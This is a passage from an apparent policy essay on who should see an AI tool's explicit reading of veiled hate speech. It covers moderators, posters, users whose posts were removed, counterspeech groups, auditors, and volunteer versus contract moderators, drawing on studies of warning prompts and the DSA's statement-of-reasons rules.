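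Softening therefore spares the reader but removes information, while explication supplies the missing information in a form that hurts more to read. A platform could partly combine them, for example by writing "The post implies that members of this group steal" and naming the group only on request. Neither team tested implied statements, so it is unknown whether this would reduce distress.

The order in which a moderator sees the post and the tool's output may matter more than the output's wording. If the abuse is open, it makes sense to show a description first ("The post compares a religious group to animals") and the raw text on request, because the raw text is harsher. If the abuse is veiled, the tool's reading is harsher than the post, so the screen should show the post first and the implied statement only if the moderator clicks for it. Moderators would then read the insult only when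 they were unsure, and the platform would get the unaided judgments it needs to measure the tool's accuracy.

Letting moderators click to reveal hidden text has drawbacks. In the *HateBuffer* group that could reveal the original insults, 85% said this helped them moderate, but 35% said it protected their well-being and 55% disagreed. One person avoided the originals and looked at only two. A moderator who never opened the implied statement would likewise avoid the insult but lose its help in moderating.

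Hiding the original altogether is worse. Participants who could not reveal the original told interviewers they now wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often because the changes had concealed a slur. Hiding the original would also make appeals unfair, because users would be defending words the moderator had not seen.

### Warning people before they post

The people who write the posts are the largest group outside the moderation team that might benefit. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues proposed showing them the implied meaning of a post before they publish it. Huang and colleagues later wrote that this "has proven" to prevent harmful posts, but they cite *Latent Hatred*, which only proposed it. The existing evidence is about warnings that don't state the implied meaning.

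The best evidence comes from a six-week randomised trial on Twitter, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). It included 219,052 users who had each written at least one reply that a classifier scored as offensive. When users in the treatment group tried to send such a reply, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. They sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and their total number of replies did not change significantly. Twitter employed all three researchers at the time.

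After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were milder, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were worse. In 18 cases the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Since the same classifier counted the offensive replies, some of these disguised ones may have been counted as improvements.

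People who repeatedly wrote offensive replies were about as likely as others to revise or cancel after their first prompt. But the effect faded with each further prompt, which suggests that it came partly from surprise.

Longer conversations have not done better. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed their comments as toxic. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. In the conversations the researchers analysed, 21% of participants reflected on what they had done and 21% were hostile to some degree. Over the following month, participants' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group. A study of this size would probably miss an effect as small as 6%, so this finding doesn't contradict the Twitter result.

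A prompt can also cite a rule. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against rules written by a community's own moderators and tells the user what to fix. Among 97,616 users in 33 communities, users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts than users without it, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. The rules matched simple patterns, such as whether a title ended in a question mark, so the trial provides little evidence about hate speech. It suggests that specific advice can save moderators work when users are willing to follow it.

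Not everyone is willing. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, held workshops with 18 people about an imagined phone keyboard that warns users as they type. The group included moderators, specialists in online hate and people who regretted toxic messages they had sent. They raised four main objections:

- Some users would take a warning as praise. One moderator imagined the reaction as "the machine knows I'm being hateful".
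- Groups would turn the scores into a game and share screenshots of the highest ones.
- Determined users would reword messages until the warning disappeared, or send a voice note instead.
- The system would wrongly flag marginalised people, who might then change how they write to suit it.

One moderator also worried that a warning could draw attention to a stereotype or insult. An implied statement would do that far more than a score, because it spells out the stereotype. But participants thought warnings could help people who use a dog whistle without knowing what it means. This was a small group giving opinions about a product that did not exist, but the third objection closely matches the feedback route.

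Warner and colleagues recommend showing users less detail, for example a simple flag instead of a percentage, and calling a message "inappropriate" instead of "toxic". For a veiled post, a platform could either report the implied claim ("Some readers may take this to mean that islanders steal") or give a vaguer notice ("This may come across as a stereotype about a group"). Reporting the claim would teach an innocent poster more, but it would also show an evasive one exactly what the tool had detected. The vaguer notice seems the better place to start, since the only measured benefit comes from a prompt that was even vaguer. The platform could then randomly assign users to either notice and see whether the extra detail changes what they post.

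Limiting how many prompts each user sees would help prevent evasion. Twitter showed each user no more than two a day. After two warnings, someone testing different versions of an insult couldn't tell whether the next version had escaped detection or they had reached the limit. They could open more accounts, but that takes time and platforms look for it.

### Reasons for a removal

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits what platforms can withhold from users about moderation decisions. When a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its rules, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must identify the law or rule, explain why the post breaks it, give the relevant facts, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible, so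 that the user can make an effective challenge.

Quoting the rule may be enough to explain why an openly hateful post was removed, but it explains very little about a veiled post, because nothing in the words themselves breaks the rule. If a platform removed the ferry company's cheerful post about bikes with a note about hateful stereotypes, the company might have no idea what it had done. If the note instead said "We understood this post to imply that islanders steal", the company could reply that it rents out bicycles.

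A reported claim would therefore be enough here, and a bare restatement would be unnecessary and insulting. The article doesn't require platforms to reproduce a tool's output, so a moderator could also explain the interpretation in their own words. But if the platform removed the post because of that interpretation, it can't easily keep the interpretation secret.

The risk of misuse is small. Users get one explanation per removed post and risk a suspension each time, which makes this a slow and risky way to test wording. Online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The database doesn't contain the posts, so it wouldn't help with inversion.

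Explanations may also improve behaviour. Katsaros and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. However, moderators may have given more explanations to users who seemed ready to listen, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

### Counterspeech, targeted groups and auditors

People who write counterspeech have to answer what a post implies, or their reply will miss the point. But spelling out the implication made little difference by itself in Damo and colleagues' counterspeech study.

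The researchers had language models reply to hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian, using four versions of the prompt. The first contained only the message, the second added the implied statement, the third added labels instead, and the fourth added both. The labels recorded whether the stereotype was explicit, how widely it generalised (to all of a group, to most of it or to its supposed nature) and what kind of trait it attributed, such as criminality or low intelligence. Three native speakers per language then chose the best of four replies to each of 25 messages.

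| Information given to the model | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Message and implied statement | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Message and labels | 25 | 31 | 15 |
| Message, implied statement and labels | 42 | 33 | 58 |

The labels account for most of the improvement. A label such as "attributes criminality to most members of the group" contains no sentence that anyone could post as an insult, so a platform could share it with counterspeech groups at little risk. Adding the implied statement to the labels helped further, especially in Italian, but a reported claim would carry the same information.

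This experiment probably understates how useful implied statements are for veiled posts, because most of the messages were openly hateful and the models could already interpret them. But people had checked the labels and statements, whereas a live tool would make mistakes. The raters judged how persuasive they found the replies, not whether any reply changed a hateful poster's mind.

Members of targeted groups may want a reading to help them explain to a moderator why a post they are reporting is hostile, or to object when the tool misreads their own jokes and slang. They have some expertise, since Jafari and Allan's participants were slightly more accurate on posts about their own group than on posts about others. A reported claim, available on request, would serve both purposes without showing the insult to anyone who would rather not see it.

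To object to a reading, people need a way to send corrections, and organised groups could abuse it. One moderator in Warner and colleagues' workshops liked the idea of correcting the system but predicted that hostile communities would mark everything they disagreed with as harmless. A platform could let people dispute readings freely but have its own staff check the disputes before changing the tool.

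Outside auditors need the most access. They have to see a tool's exact output to measure how often it adds hostility that isn't in the post, because a moderator's tidied-up version would hide the exaggerations. A reported claim is enough only if the tool itself writes in that form. Auditors also need to enter their own posts, including many innocent ones. Hartmann and colleagues needed millions of queries to audit commercial classifiers, and nobody could do the same with a tool that runs only inside a moderation queue.

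There are few auditors, so a platform can vet them, log their queries and give them a separate copy of the tool without the newest codes. If the platform refuses them access, the only published figures on the tool's accuracy will be its own.

### Who counts as a trained moderator

A strict training requirement would exclude many online moderators. Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, and volunteers set and enforce the rules in each. The five moderators in Warner and colleagues' workshops had 26 years of combined experience moderating communities on Reddit, Discord and Twitch. Requiring training by an employer would probably exclude all five while admitting a recent hire at an outsourcing firm.

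That would be a bad tradeoff for implicit hate. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that commercial moderators often lack the cultural context of the communities they judge, and context matters most when a post is veiled. A volunteer who has run a forum for islanders for ten years needs less help with the bicycle joke than a contractor abroad does, but is much better able to notice when the tool is wrong.

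Volunteer moderators are harder to vet, and confining the tool to the moderation queue doesn't work as well for them. On many platforms, anyone can start a community and become its moderator. That person could post an insult from a second account, report it, read the tool's interpretation, and try again with different words. A platform could reduce this misuse by limiting the number of explanations each community gets per day. It could also offer the tool only to communities above a certain age and size, but small or new communities would then not have it.

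Foote and colleagues' study shows that volunteers can make careful decisions about access themselves. The researchers needed privileged access to moderation records, so they approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities. Seven communities agreed after discussing the benefits and the risks to their users.

Contractors often work to strict quotas, so they may have no time to open an implied statement or puzzle over a softened comment. In *HateBuffer*, softened comments took 44% longer to review than the originals. Contractors also leave in large numbers. In 2025 Telus, a Canadian outsourcing company, cut roughly 2,000 jobs in Barcelona after Meta ended a moderation contract there. If those workers had used an explication tool, the platform would have had to close about 2,000 accounts at once and would have lost the people who knew what mistakes the tool made.

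Employees are losing their jobs as well. Also in 2025, TikTok moved to replace a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin with AI and outside contractors, and the staff went on strike. As Meta also hands more of its content review to AI, restricting the output to moderators increasingly means that hardly anyone sees it. The shift to AI is uneven across platforms. According to X's transparency report for 2024, which Park and colleagues cite, 99.75% of removed hate posts had needed a human moderator.

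A smaller moderation workforce makes the output easier to confine, because there are fewer people to vet and fewer who could leak it. It also means software may act on a misreading that no person has seen. The user whose post is removed could then be the first person able to notice the error, but only if the platform tells them how it interpreted the post.

The moderators who remain may have a harder job. If AI handles the obvious cases, most of the posts left for them will be veiled, disputed or under appeal, and those are the posts for which they would most often open the implied statement. Each moderator would therefore read more of these insults, even though fewer people would see them.

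A platform could avoid arguing over job titles by tying access to decisions. Anyone responsible for deciding a report, whether an employee, a contractor or an established volunteer, would see the tool's output for that post only. An independent body hearing an appeal would also see that output, as would the user who has to respond to it.
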